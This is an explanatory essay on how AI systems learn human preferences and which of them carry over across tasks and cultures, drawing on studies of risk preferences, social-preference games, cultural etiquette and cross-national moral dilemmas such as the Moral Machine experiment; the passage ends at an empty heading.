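# Which Learned Human Preferences Travel Across Contexts and Which Are Local

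## Preferences, values and conventions, and what it means for them to travel

Robots, chatbots and other AI systems learn what people want from the choices people make, the ratings they give and the behaviour they demonstrate. These examples come from particular people doing particular tasks. One family shows a robot how it likes the table laid, or a group of raters compares a chatbot's answers, and developers then deploy the system with other people and on other tasks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that a few thousand people supply the judgements behind language models that billions use.

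Some of what a system learns this way also holds in the new setting, and some is only a custom of the home, culture or task it came from. A *context* is the setting in which someone expresses a preference: the place, the people, the culture, the task and the time. *Transfer* means using in one context what a system learned in another. A preference is *portable* if it predicts people's judgements in contexts where the system did not learn it, and *local* if it predicts them only where it did.

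### A rule at the dinner table

In South Korea, the oldest person at a meal should get food first, and everyone else should wait for that person to start eating, according to Evason's entry *South Korean Culture* in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to customs. Suppose a robot that helps at dinner in a home with this rule learns to bring the grandmother her bowl first. It has learned several things at once, and some of them apply in more contexts than others.

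It has learned a *preference*, which is a ranking of options that a person expresses by choosing, rating or acting. The family ranks "grandmother first" above "grandson first". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. On the usual view, a choice is evidence of a preference, but it can mislead. Someone who picks wood over bricks may want to keep warm, and would pick the bricks if she were building a shelter.

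A *value* is a general aim that explains many separate preferences. Respect for elders explains the serving order, and also why younger Koreans defer to an elder's opinion and lower their gaze. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind the most widely used model of human values, distinguishes values from norms and attitudes because values go beyond specific actions and situations. People also rank their values, and this ranking guides what they do because most acts serve one value but work against another.

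The serving order is also a *norm*, a shared expectation in a group about what people should do in a kind of situation. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri says a social norm exists when enough people believe that a rule exists and applies to a type of situation, expect enough others to follow it, and want to follow it themselves on that condition. She would brush her teeth whatever other people did, but she would not ask for a salary based on her education if she expected her co-workers to base theirs on seniority.

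A *convention* is a norm that binds because the group follows it, and that could have been otherwise. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out clause by clause. A regularity in some recurring situation is a convention in a population when:

- everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to;
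- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants universal conformity, provided that all but one at most conform anyway;
- the same would be true of some other regularity that nobody could follow at the same time;
- all of this is common knowledge in the population.

Driving on the right fits well, since driving on the left would do the job too. Serving the oldest first fits less neatly. A family could start with the guest, the cook or the youngest child and dinner would still work, so there are alternatives. But age has something to do with respect for elders, whereas the right-hand side of the road has nothing in particular to do with safety. Some philosophers conclude that conventionality comes in degrees, and one of them, Cailin O'Connor, expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. (Bicchieri draws the boundaries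 differently. She files etiquette under convention, and keeps "social norm" for rules that often go against narrow self-interest.)

### Whether it travels depends on what "it" is

In the United States, the robot would encounter a different rule. According to Evason's *American Culture*, people wait until everyone has a seat and a plate, and the host often gives the signal to begin. "Oldest first" is a local rule that would not apply in an American home. If the robot had instead learned "show consideration for the others at the table", which fits the same evenings in Korea, that would still apply after the move.

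*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) builds this difference of level into a test for language models. The model reads short scenes based on Cultural Atlas etiquette for 75 countries and judges whether a character behaved acceptably. Depending on the condition, it gets a specific rule of thumb, only the name of the country, or the country together with an abstract value. In one Egyptian scene, Michael eagerly empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. He is trying to act on the value, which is appreciation for the host's effort. But the rule of thumb is to leave a little food, so the correct answer, which can't be worked out from the value alone, is that he behaved unacceptably.

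Some direct evidence suggests that values hold where behaviour differs, though it is less tidy than the dinner example. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which a given value matters. The researchers expected the examples to differ by country, but answers varied so much within each country that only two large differences emerged. In one, 62% of the Brazilians and 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment. Both differences involved the Indian sample, whose answers the researchers often struggled to interpret. In a second study, Brazilian and British students tried to match behaviours to the values they came from. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 correctly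 and the British 110 of 137, including many behaviours that had come mainly from the other country. So people mostly recognise a foreign example of a value even when they would not have thought of it themselves. One exception was "Living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84% of the Brazilians matched to self-discipline and 83% of the British to freedom.

Differences within each country matter as much as similarities between countries. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in how they rank values, while the average rankings of most societal groups are similar. A preference can therefore be local to a person, and a system that adjusts only for nationality will miss these individual differences.

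A preference described more generally applies in more contexts but gives less guidance. The political theorist Michael Walzer made this point about morality, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral relativism* (1998). Prohibitions on killing the innocent are found across cultures, but societies differ over who counts as innocent. Research cited by Hanel and colleagues shows a similar pattern for equality. Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less strongly, and in Turkey, valuing equality more was associated with endorsing gender equality slightly less.

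### Three questions about reach

Even with the level fixed, "does this preference travel?" can mean three things:

- Do people elsewhere share it?
- Do the people who hold it think that it applies elsewhere?
- Ought anyone to apply it elsewhere?

Philosophers make similar distinctions in the debate over moral relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality from the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group. It treats the view that we should tolerate people we disagree with as a further, normative claim. How widely ordinary people believe their own moral judgements apply is a separate empirical question.

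The answers can differ. A Korean grandmother may care a good deal about the serving order at her own table but see nothing wrong with an American family that ignores it. Someone else may condemn cruelty to animals everywhere while knowing that many people elsewhere disagree. Psychologists distinguish conventional rules from moral ones by whether people apply them only to their own group or to everyone. Portability, as defined above, concerns only whether people elsewhere share the preference.

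A survey cannot settle whether anyone ought to apply a preference in another context. Most philosophers think that tolerance does not follow from disagreement between societies or from the relativity of moral truth, though many people assume it does. A claim about how we should treat those we disagree with needs its own moral argument. Agreement doesn't settle the question either, because a preference that everyone shares may still be a bad one to act on.

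### Why people act differently in different contexts

Behaviour may differ between two contexts because people want different things, because the facts differ, or because some consideration matters more in one than in the other.

Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Etiquette in Afghanistan* describes a guest of honour in an Afghan home sitting at the far end of the room, away from the entrance, with the others seated in order of precedence. When only the family is eating, age always takes precedence. The seating changes because a guest is present, not because the household has changed its mind about anything. Critics of the idea that moralities differ fundamentally argue similarly that much apparent moral disagreement comes from different religious or metaphysical beliefs, or from people pursuing the same values under different conditions. Relativists grant this for some cases and deny it for others,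 such as whether it is right to eat animals or to sacrifice one innocent person to save a hundred.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) opens with an example of a change of weight, in which a robot carries things around a kitchen. The robot can pass straight over the stove when it is off, but should keep some distance as it heats up and more when it is on high. The person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, but distance from the stove goes from not mattering to mattering a great deal. The heat is itself a fact, so the line between a change of weight and a change in the facts is not sharp. It is still worth drawing, because a system can know that the stove is hot without knowing how much that should matter.

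Sometimes the rule itself differs. In Afghanistan, according to Evason's *Afghan Culture*, it is polite to leave some food at the end of a meal because this shows the host that there was enough, while an empty plate is a request for more. In India, according to HuffPost's *If You Don't Finish Your Plate In These Countries*, diners should finish everything as a mark of respect for the food. That is a travel article's one-line generalisation about more than a billion people, so it is best taken as an illustration, and the practical point does not depend on it. A robot that knows the Afghan seating rule only needs to see who has come in, but if it has the wrong rule about plates, it will clear the table at the wrong moment however long it observes the guests.

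### How systems learn preferences

The most common way to learn people's preferences is to show them two options and ask which they prefer. For a language model, the options are two answers to the same request, and each record has the form "answer A is preferred to answer B for prompt P". For a robot, they might be two positions of its arm. Developers use many such records to train a *reward model*, a function that scores outcomes or responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then adjust the language model or the robot so that its behavior earns high scores.

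To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ are the scores of the two options, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s(A)}}{e^{s(A)} + e^{s(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.5. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about $1/1.37 \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Training starts from the choices people actually made and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

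A score gap of 1 can arise in different ways. Every rater may lean mildly towards A, or 73% may always want A and 27% always want B, because they are different people or have different uses for the answer. A single score for each answer cannot distinguish these cases. Gârbacea gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. A model trained on the pooled judgements will optimise for directness, which suits the 40% badly. Circumstances can produce the same split. A software engineer debugging production code wants a different explanation from a student new to programming, and if the record contains only the prompt and the two answers, it does not show which of them was choosing.

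A system can also learn by watching people. The simplest way is to copy the action they take in each state, but copying tends to fail when the new situation is unlike the old ones. The robot can instead infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and use that function to choose actions in states it has never seen. If the grandmother sits in the chair by the window, a robot that copies might learn to take the first bowl to that chair. By inferring a reward, it might instead learn that the oldest person eats first, and still serve her first when she changes seats, although other rewards would usually explain the same dinners equally well.

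### What different kinds of evidence can show

Behavioural economists give the same person several tasks, so they can test whether a preference measured in one, such as a dislike of risk, predicts what that person does in another. Cross-national surveys of values show how similarly people rank abstract aims, but the Turkish findings on equality are a reason not to infer conduct directly from those rankings. *Situated judgements*, meaning judgements about what to do in a specific described case, are closer to conduct, and researchers can put the same case to people in many countries. When researchers repeat surveys of everyday norms across societies and decades, they can see how much a rule depends on the society, the situation and the period. To find out how widely people think their own rules apply, researchers have to ask them directly whether an act would still be wrong somewhere else.

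Observed behaviour is the most concrete evidence, but it has to be interpreted carefully. Bicchieri imagines a culture where bribery is widespread and tolerated even though many people personally condemn corruption. Someone who only watched what people there did would get their convictions wrong. Studies of household robots record what people want in one kind of place, in enough detail to show differences between homes. Datasets of preferences between language-model answers are far larger and show where raters agree and disagree, but they often record little about the circumstances in which each rater chose. In controlled tests, researchers decide what a model learns from and then change the setting, so they can say what the model carried over and why. That is hard to establish for a person, whose lifetime of training is unrecorded.

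## Whether one person's preferences hold across tasks

Preferences should transfer most easily when the same person does a different task, because the person's culture, upbringing and memories stay the same. In many standard models, economists have long assumed that each person has a single degree of *risk aversion* (how much money they would give up on average to avoid uncertainty) that governs all their financial decisions. Researchers then estimate it in one context and use it in a model of another.

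A person's preference can keep the same level across tasks, or only the same rank relative to other people's. If the level is stable, the same number describes a person's caution in both tasks. If only the rank is stable, someone who is more cautious than her colleagues in one task is also more cautious than them in the other, although everyone may be more cautious in one task. Researchers usually measure stability of rank with a correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two tasks put people in the same order, and 0 means knowing the order in one doesn't help predict the order in the other. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of the differences between people in one task that the other can account for, so a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16%.

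### Insurance and retirement savings

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, used the deductibles that households chose for their car and home insurance to test whether each household had the same level of risk aversion in both. A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays, so a household that pays extra for a low one shows some aversion to risk. The data were inconsistent with a single level per household, and many households were more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

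To infer risk aversion from a household's choice of deductible, the researchers had to assume that households judge their chances of a claim correctly and maximise expected utility. A household that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe will buy a low deductible and look more risk-averse than it is. The result held under several changes to the model. Still, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) argue in *How General Are Risk Preferences* that complete consistency may be impossible to test robustly, because any such test also tests the assumptions.

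Einav and colleagues therefore studied rank. In 2004 the aluminium company Alcoa gave many of its American workers a new set of benefits, and they had to make fresh choices. The researchers compared six decisions by 12,752 employees. Five were about how much insurance to buy, and the sixth was how much of their 401(k) contributions, which are retirement savings, to put in the least risky funds. The options within each decision differed almost entirely in financial risk, so liking a particular doctor, for example, could not affect the choice. The rank correlations were:

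| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| 401(k) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

All of these correlations are positive, and they tend to be higher when the two decisions are more alike. Choices about the two kinds of disability cover are fairly well correlated, while the retirement choice is almost uncorrelated with any of the insurance choices. The researchers controlled for predicted and actual claims, because people who expect to be ill might buy more of every kind of cover, and the correlations between insurance choices fell only slightly.

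An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given choice about four times as well as a rich set of demographic facts did, even though the correlations between the choices look small. A system could therefore guess how much dental cover someone wants better from their health plan than from their age, sex and salary. Einav and colleagues also estimated that a single level of risk aversion per person could explain all six choices for just over 30% of the employees, after allowing everyone to be more cautious in some kinds of decision than in others.

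Part of the gap between insurance and retirement savings may come from how employees made these choices. They chose all five kinds of cover on the same worksheet in the same enrolment period, so someone who ticked the most generous option on every line would look consistently cautious. They set their 401(k) allocation separately. The size of the stakes may also matter. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' choices of deductible in three kinds of property insurance and of maximum payout in two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households was stable between contexts with similar stakes but not between contexts with very different stakes, and differences in wealth or access to credit did not seem to explain this.

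### Asking people and watching them gamble

Insurance choices are real, but they cover a narrow range of life. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, aged 20 to 36, a full day of tests that produced 39 measures of risk-taking. Of these, 22 came from questionnaires about attitudes ("Are you generally a risk-taking person?"), eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling, and nine came from behavioural tasks, most with real money at stake. In one task, participants pump up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts.

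The average correlation between a questionnaire measure and a behavioural one was 0.06, although researchers often use the two kinds interchangeably. The questionnaire measures correlated 0.20 with one another on average, and the behavioural measures only 0.08. Someone who pumps the balloon more than most people do is therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to pick the riskier lottery. When the researchers ranked all the participants on each behavioural task and averaged each person's ranks, the result was almost the same as if they had ranked people at random.

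The questionnaires were better than the behavioural tasks at predicting risky activities outside the laboratory, correlating 0.13 on average with reports of such activities, against 0.03 for the tasks. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score that captures what many of the measures have in common. It accounted for much of the variation in many questionnaires and in some risky activities, but for little or none in the behavioural tasks. The general score was also very stable, correlating 0.85 with its earlier value among 109 participants who repeated the tests six months later, compared with an average of 0.46 for individual behavioural measures.

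This is a surprise if you think that talk is cheap and only choices with money attached reveal what people want. One worry is that the questionnaires and the activity reports both rely on people describing themselves, so a flattering self-image could produce agreement between them. Frey and colleagues point to research on impulsivity, a neighbouring trait, in which people's self-reports correlated about 0.5 with what others said about them, while behavioural tasks correlated only about 0.1. So the self-reports contain more than self-image. (These questionnaires mostly ask about risk in recognisable situations. Whether questionnaires about abstract values predict concrete judgements is a different matter.)

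A general score still leaves a lot out. All the factors together explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Much of the rest of the explained variation belonged to particular areas such as health, investment, recreation and work. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) uses separate questions to measure how attracted people are to risks in each of six areas and how often they take them. As the title suggests, general risk preference was a disappointing predictor of frequency. That is compatible with the results from Basel and Berlin, where the general factor left most of the variation unexplained.

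### When choosing and pricing disagree

Even when the options stay exactly the same, the way of asking can change the answer. The best-known example is *preference reversal*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in the early 1970s. Take two bets:

- The safe bet has a 90% chance of paying £10, and otherwise pays nothing. On average it pays £9.
- The long shot has a 20% chance of paying £50, and otherwise pays nothing. On average it pays £10.

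Suppose Anna has to choose between a safe bet and a long shot, and she takes the safe bet. Then someone asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet if she owned it. She says £8 for the safe bet and £12 for the long shot. She ranks the safe bet higher when she chooses and the long shot higher when she sets prices, though the bets are the same.

She can lose money if she acts on both rankings. Suppose she owns the long shot. She prefers the safe bet, so she swaps, and then she sells the safe bet for £8. If the long shot is really worth £12 to her, she will pay up to £12 to get it back, which leaves her with the bet she started with and up to £4 less.

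A common explanation is that people give more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people give more weight to the £50 prize when they set one. In a straight choice, the high chance of winning counts for more. In the experiments, people who choose the safe bet often put a higher price on the long shot, while the opposite combination is much rarer. Random mistakes would not explain this pattern well, because they should produce reversals in both directions.

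Frey and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the disagreement between behavioural tasks. On the *constructed-preferences* view, people often have no ready-made ranking and work one out on the spot, using the cues in the question and the state they are in. Tasks that look interchangeable to a researcher can therefore prompt different rankings. A reward model trained on Anna's choices will score the safe bet higher, while one trained on her prices will score the long shot higher. Collecting a thousand more answers in the same format would reduce the model's uncertainty without showing which format to trust.

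### Generosity in games and outside them

Economists measure social preferences with simple games played for money between strangers. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, who has no say. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by keeping the money. The *prisoner's dilemma* is a two-person version in which each player either cooperates or doesn't.

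In 2014 Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand reported that Americans recruited online who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, a general tendency they called the "cooperative phenotype". Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for it in more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions to the public good at 0.31 in the American sample, 0.22 in Norway, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. The Swedish and Austrian participants were students in a laboratory, while the Americans were adults answering online, so the lower figures may have nothing to do with nationality. In Norway, giving in the dictator game barely correlated with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, at 0.05.

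Reigstad and colleagues conclude that cooperation is stable across settings and over time. About four months after the first round of games, Norwegians who had given nothing in both the dictator game and the public goods game cooperated at a rate of around 30%, compared with roughly 50% for those who had shared part of their money in both. The difference is real, but it is consistent with considerable change in individuals. The researchers also scored each person's stability as one minus the change in their average cooperation, and classed 70.8% of the responses as highly stable. But this threshold is lenient, since a person who goes from giving 50% to giving 20% scores 0.7, which counts as high.

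Willingness to punish selfish players seems to be a separate preference. Reigstad and colleagues found it mostly uncorrelated with cooperation, and *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023) also separates the two in a large set of games. That study's participants were English speakers outside the United States and Europe who played in real time for substantial sums, so the general tendency to cooperate isn't limited to small online games with Americans.

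The transfer described so far is from one game to another. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether behavior in games predicts behavior outside them. Participants came to a laboratory on three days in the same week. On the first day, they answered 20 questions about past good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games, including dictator and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and as each participant left, the researchers staged one of five situations in which the participant could give money or help someone.

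Behaviour in the games did not significantly explain any of the field behaviours or the past good deeds. The version published in 2019 reaches the same conclusion. The paper also pools earlier studies of this kind, in which 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field were statistically significant and the average correlation was 0.14.

A single chance to help is a poor measure of how helpful someone is, because even a generous person may be late for a train. But this cannot fully explain the result, since the games also failed to predict answers to a questionnaire that covers many acts over a long time. Researchers deliberately strip the games of context, giving players an anonymous partner, a fixed sum and a few possible moves, whereas a person at the laboratory door can see who needs help and can walk past. A system that learned how generous someone is from a dictator game would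 have little basis for predicting which charity appeals they would answer.

### Unstable preferences or noisy measures?

Low correlations do not prove that people want different things in different tasks. If a measure is noisy, it will correlate weakly with everything, including itself a month later. Psychologists call the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise its *reliability*, and often estimate it by giving the same test twice. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of two measures, the standard correction is

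$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1 \, \rho_2}}$$

The average retest correlations from Basel and Berlin are 0.68 for questionnaires and 0.46 for behavioural measures. The observed correlation between the two kinds of measure is 0.06. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the retest correlations, about 0.56, corrects for unreliability and raises it to about 0.11. Frey and colleagues made the correction properly, for each pair of measures. The correlations increased substantially, but the gap between the behavioural tasks and everything else remained. The team was wary of the corrected figures for the least reliable tasks, because dividing by a small and uncertain number can produce very large correlations.

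*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of the question, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Estimated reliability averaged 0.61 for questionnaires about attitudes, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was around 0.1 or lower. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2% of the variation in agreement between pairs of measures, whether they were the same kind of measure accounted for 7.5%, and reliability accounted for less than 1%.

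Bagaïni and colleagues see little support here for the idea that noise is the main reason measures disagree. The result is good evidence about why some pairs of measures agree more than others, but weaker evidence about the overall level of agreement. If nearly all behavioural tasks are about equally noisy, noise will lower all their correlations without explaining why some correlations are lower than others.

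Behavioural tasks in the 2025 data correlated 0.20 with one another on average. Dividing by their reliability of 0.25 to correct for noise gives 0.8, which would mean that they mostly measure the same thing, but imprecisely. The same calculation with the figures from Basel and Berlin, 0.08 divided by 0.46, gives only 0.17. Dividing one average by another is crude, but the choice of tasks could plausibly explain the difference. The behavioural tasks in the 2025 data were nearly all about money, while Frey and colleagues' ranged from lotteries to a driving test. The corrected correlation between questionnaires and behavioural tasks is only about 0.26, even in the 2025 data. So noise may explain much of the disagreement between similar gambles, but it does not seem enough to explain the gap between what people say about risk and how they gamble.

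Among Alcoa employees, health insurance and retirement choices were more closely related for those who rebalanced their retirement portfolios than for those who didn't, with a correlation of 0.08 versus 0.05 on one estimate. Einav and colleagues note that financially sophisticated people may have more consistent preferences, or may just make fewer mistakes in acting on them, and these data leave that question open too.

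The two explanations call for different data. If the problem is noise, a system can ask the same person more questions of the same kind and average the answers. If the person's preferences depend on the task, the system has to observe them in the new task, because more data from the old one will not help much.

### People differ more than countries do

When one person's choices are a poor guide to their other choices, those other choices could instead be predicted from what is typical where the person lives. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides data for checking how much that would help. Its Global Preference Survey measured patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and taking revenge) in representative samples totalling 80,000 people from 76 countries. For risk, respondents made a series of hypothetical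 choices between a lottery and a sure payment, and rated their general willingness to take risks.

Many of the most patient populations are in Europe and the English-speaking world, and risk-taking is especially common in Africa and the Middle East. But these preferences vary more within countries than between them, much as Schwartz found for values.

Noise exaggerates the imbalance in this comparison. One person's answers to two questions contain a good deal of error, which counts as variation within the country. Most of the random error cancels out in a national average, which usually covers about 1,000 people. But whole populations can also differ in how they use a rating scale, and averaging does not remove those differences, so they can make countries look further apart than they are.

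Falk and colleagues chose the survey's questions, and the weight of each, by testing which ones best predicted German participants' choices in experiments with real money. They then pretested the questions in 22 countries and adjusted the sums of money to local incomes. The resulting measures predict behaviour in similar ways almost everywhere. Patient people are more likely to save, people who tolerate risk are more likely to be self-employed and to smoke, and altruistic people are more likely to donate and volunteer. Women are less willing than men to take risks in almost every country, but how patience changes with age seems to depend on how developed the country is.

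## Moral judgements compared across cultures

People's caution and generosity often change with the task. Moral judgements could be steadier, since someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person usually thinks so in more than one kind of situation. Researchers put the same case to people in many countries to find out whether they agree.

Cultures can agree on a moral consideration's *direction* (whether it makes an action better or worse), its *strength* (how much it counts) or its *priority* (whether it takes precedence when it conflicts with another). Two countries could agree that a car should save more people rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old, but disagree about whether it should save one child or two pensioners.

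### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these comparisons, collected judgements through a website. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid a fatal accident. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. They made 39.6 million decisions in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories.

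Most of the dilemmas focused on one of six contrasts: number, age, gender, fitness, social status, and people versus pets. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each mattered on its own.

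"The Moral Machine experiment" measured each preference as a difference in probability. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones, which means that people choosing between the two spared the young about 75% of the time. The preferences for saving people over pets and for saving more lives were also strong, while those for saving pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course were weak.

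Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Age, education, gender, income, politics and religion each shifted the preferences by less than 0.1, and none of them reversed a preference. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example, but women had the stronger preference.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their nine preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

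- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

The clusters differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status are both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also have a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and an unusually strong preference for sparing women, though people in nearly all countries favoured women to some degree. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled the preferences so that those that vary slightly between countries counted as much as those that vary a lot. The clusters therefore show which countries resemble each other, but not how much they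 differ.

Some differences correlate with a country's institutions and culture. People in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number.

The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the clusters match established cultural groupings, which random clicking would not produce. But if the site attracted young people interested in technology everywhere, countries may look more alike in these data than they are.

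### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The same website offered a "Classic" mode with three versions of a well-known philosophical puzzle. In all three, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person:

- In *Switch*, he can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker.
- In *Loop*, he can also divert it, but the five are saved only because the body of the worker on the side track stops the trolley.
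- In *Footbridge*, he can push a large man off a bridge into its path.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The three cases ranked in this order in all 42 countries.

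The levels varied a good deal between countries. Small samples produce some differences by chance, and these should shrink as the samples get larger. The gap between Switch and Loop converged on a similar small value in the countries with the most respondents. The gap between Loop and Footbridge did not converge, so people in different countries probably do differ in how much worse they find it to push the man.

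Americans are among the most willing to sacrifice in the West, while people in China and Japan are among the least willing in the East. The large gap between them is therefore a poor measure of the difference between West and East, though earlier studies often treated it as one. A system that learned an "Eastern" level of approval from Chinese data would be wrong about several other Asian countries.

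Awad and colleagues link approval levels to *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Earlier research, all of it Western, found that people trust someone less if they endorse the sacrifice, and losing trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. Among the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated 0.67 with approval in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. These correlations are strong, but countries differ in many ways at once. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

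### Personal force and intention

Footbridge differs from Switch in that the man's death is the means of saving the five, not a side effect, and someone has to physically push him. Joshua Greene and colleagues tested the effects of these two differences separately in 2009. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated their experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into the Moral Machine's three clusters.

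One group read that the man could be pushed off the bridge with a pole, and the other read that a switch could drop him from it. This comparison was meant to isolate the effect of personal force. Both groups rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). They also rated a matching dilemma about a speedboat and drowning swimmers.

A second experiment tested for an interaction, in which one factor matters more when the other is present. Greene had found that Americans object more strongly to using someone's death as a means when it also takes personal force. The researchers used a Bayes factor, which measures how many times better a model with the effect fits the data than a model without it. They had decided in advance to count values above 10 as strong evidence for the effect, values below 0.1 as strong evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

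| | Western | Southern | Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in rating when the act needs personal force: trolley | 0.59 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| The same: speedboat | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Extra fall when the act needs force and the death is a means: trolley | 1.23 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| Bayes factor for this extra fall | about 150 billion | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| People in the trolley interaction test | 2,971 | 690 | 323 |

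The effect of personal force passed the threshold in every cluster and in both stories, which is fairly solid evidence of the effect's direction. Using the victim's death as a means also lowered approval in all three clusters when tested separately.

The interaction is clear only in the West. The researchers wanted 1,800 people per cluster to test it and got far fewer in the South and East, so the Eastern result does not show that the interaction is missing there. When they included people who already knew the trolley problem, the evidence for the interaction became strong in the South but stayed inconclusive in the East. In the speedboat story, the evidence was inconclusive in both the South and the East, with or without those people. The paper counts the South as a successful replication, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

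Bago and colleagues also expected these effects to be stronger in collectivistic countries, but their planned tests were inconclusive. They suggested that later researchers look at cultural *tightness*, the strength of a society's norms and its intolerance of people who break them. Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025) did so in *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, using two datasets covering 57 samples in 23 countries. Personal force again lowered approval overall, but the effect was smaller in tighter cultures, in cultures that value mastery (ambition and getting ahead), and in those that score high on "dynamic externality", which involves a belief in outside forces such as fate. With only 23 countries, it is hard to tell which of these traits is responsible. The reanalysis gives some reason to expect the effect to have the same direction across cultures but vary in strength.

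### Small-scale societies

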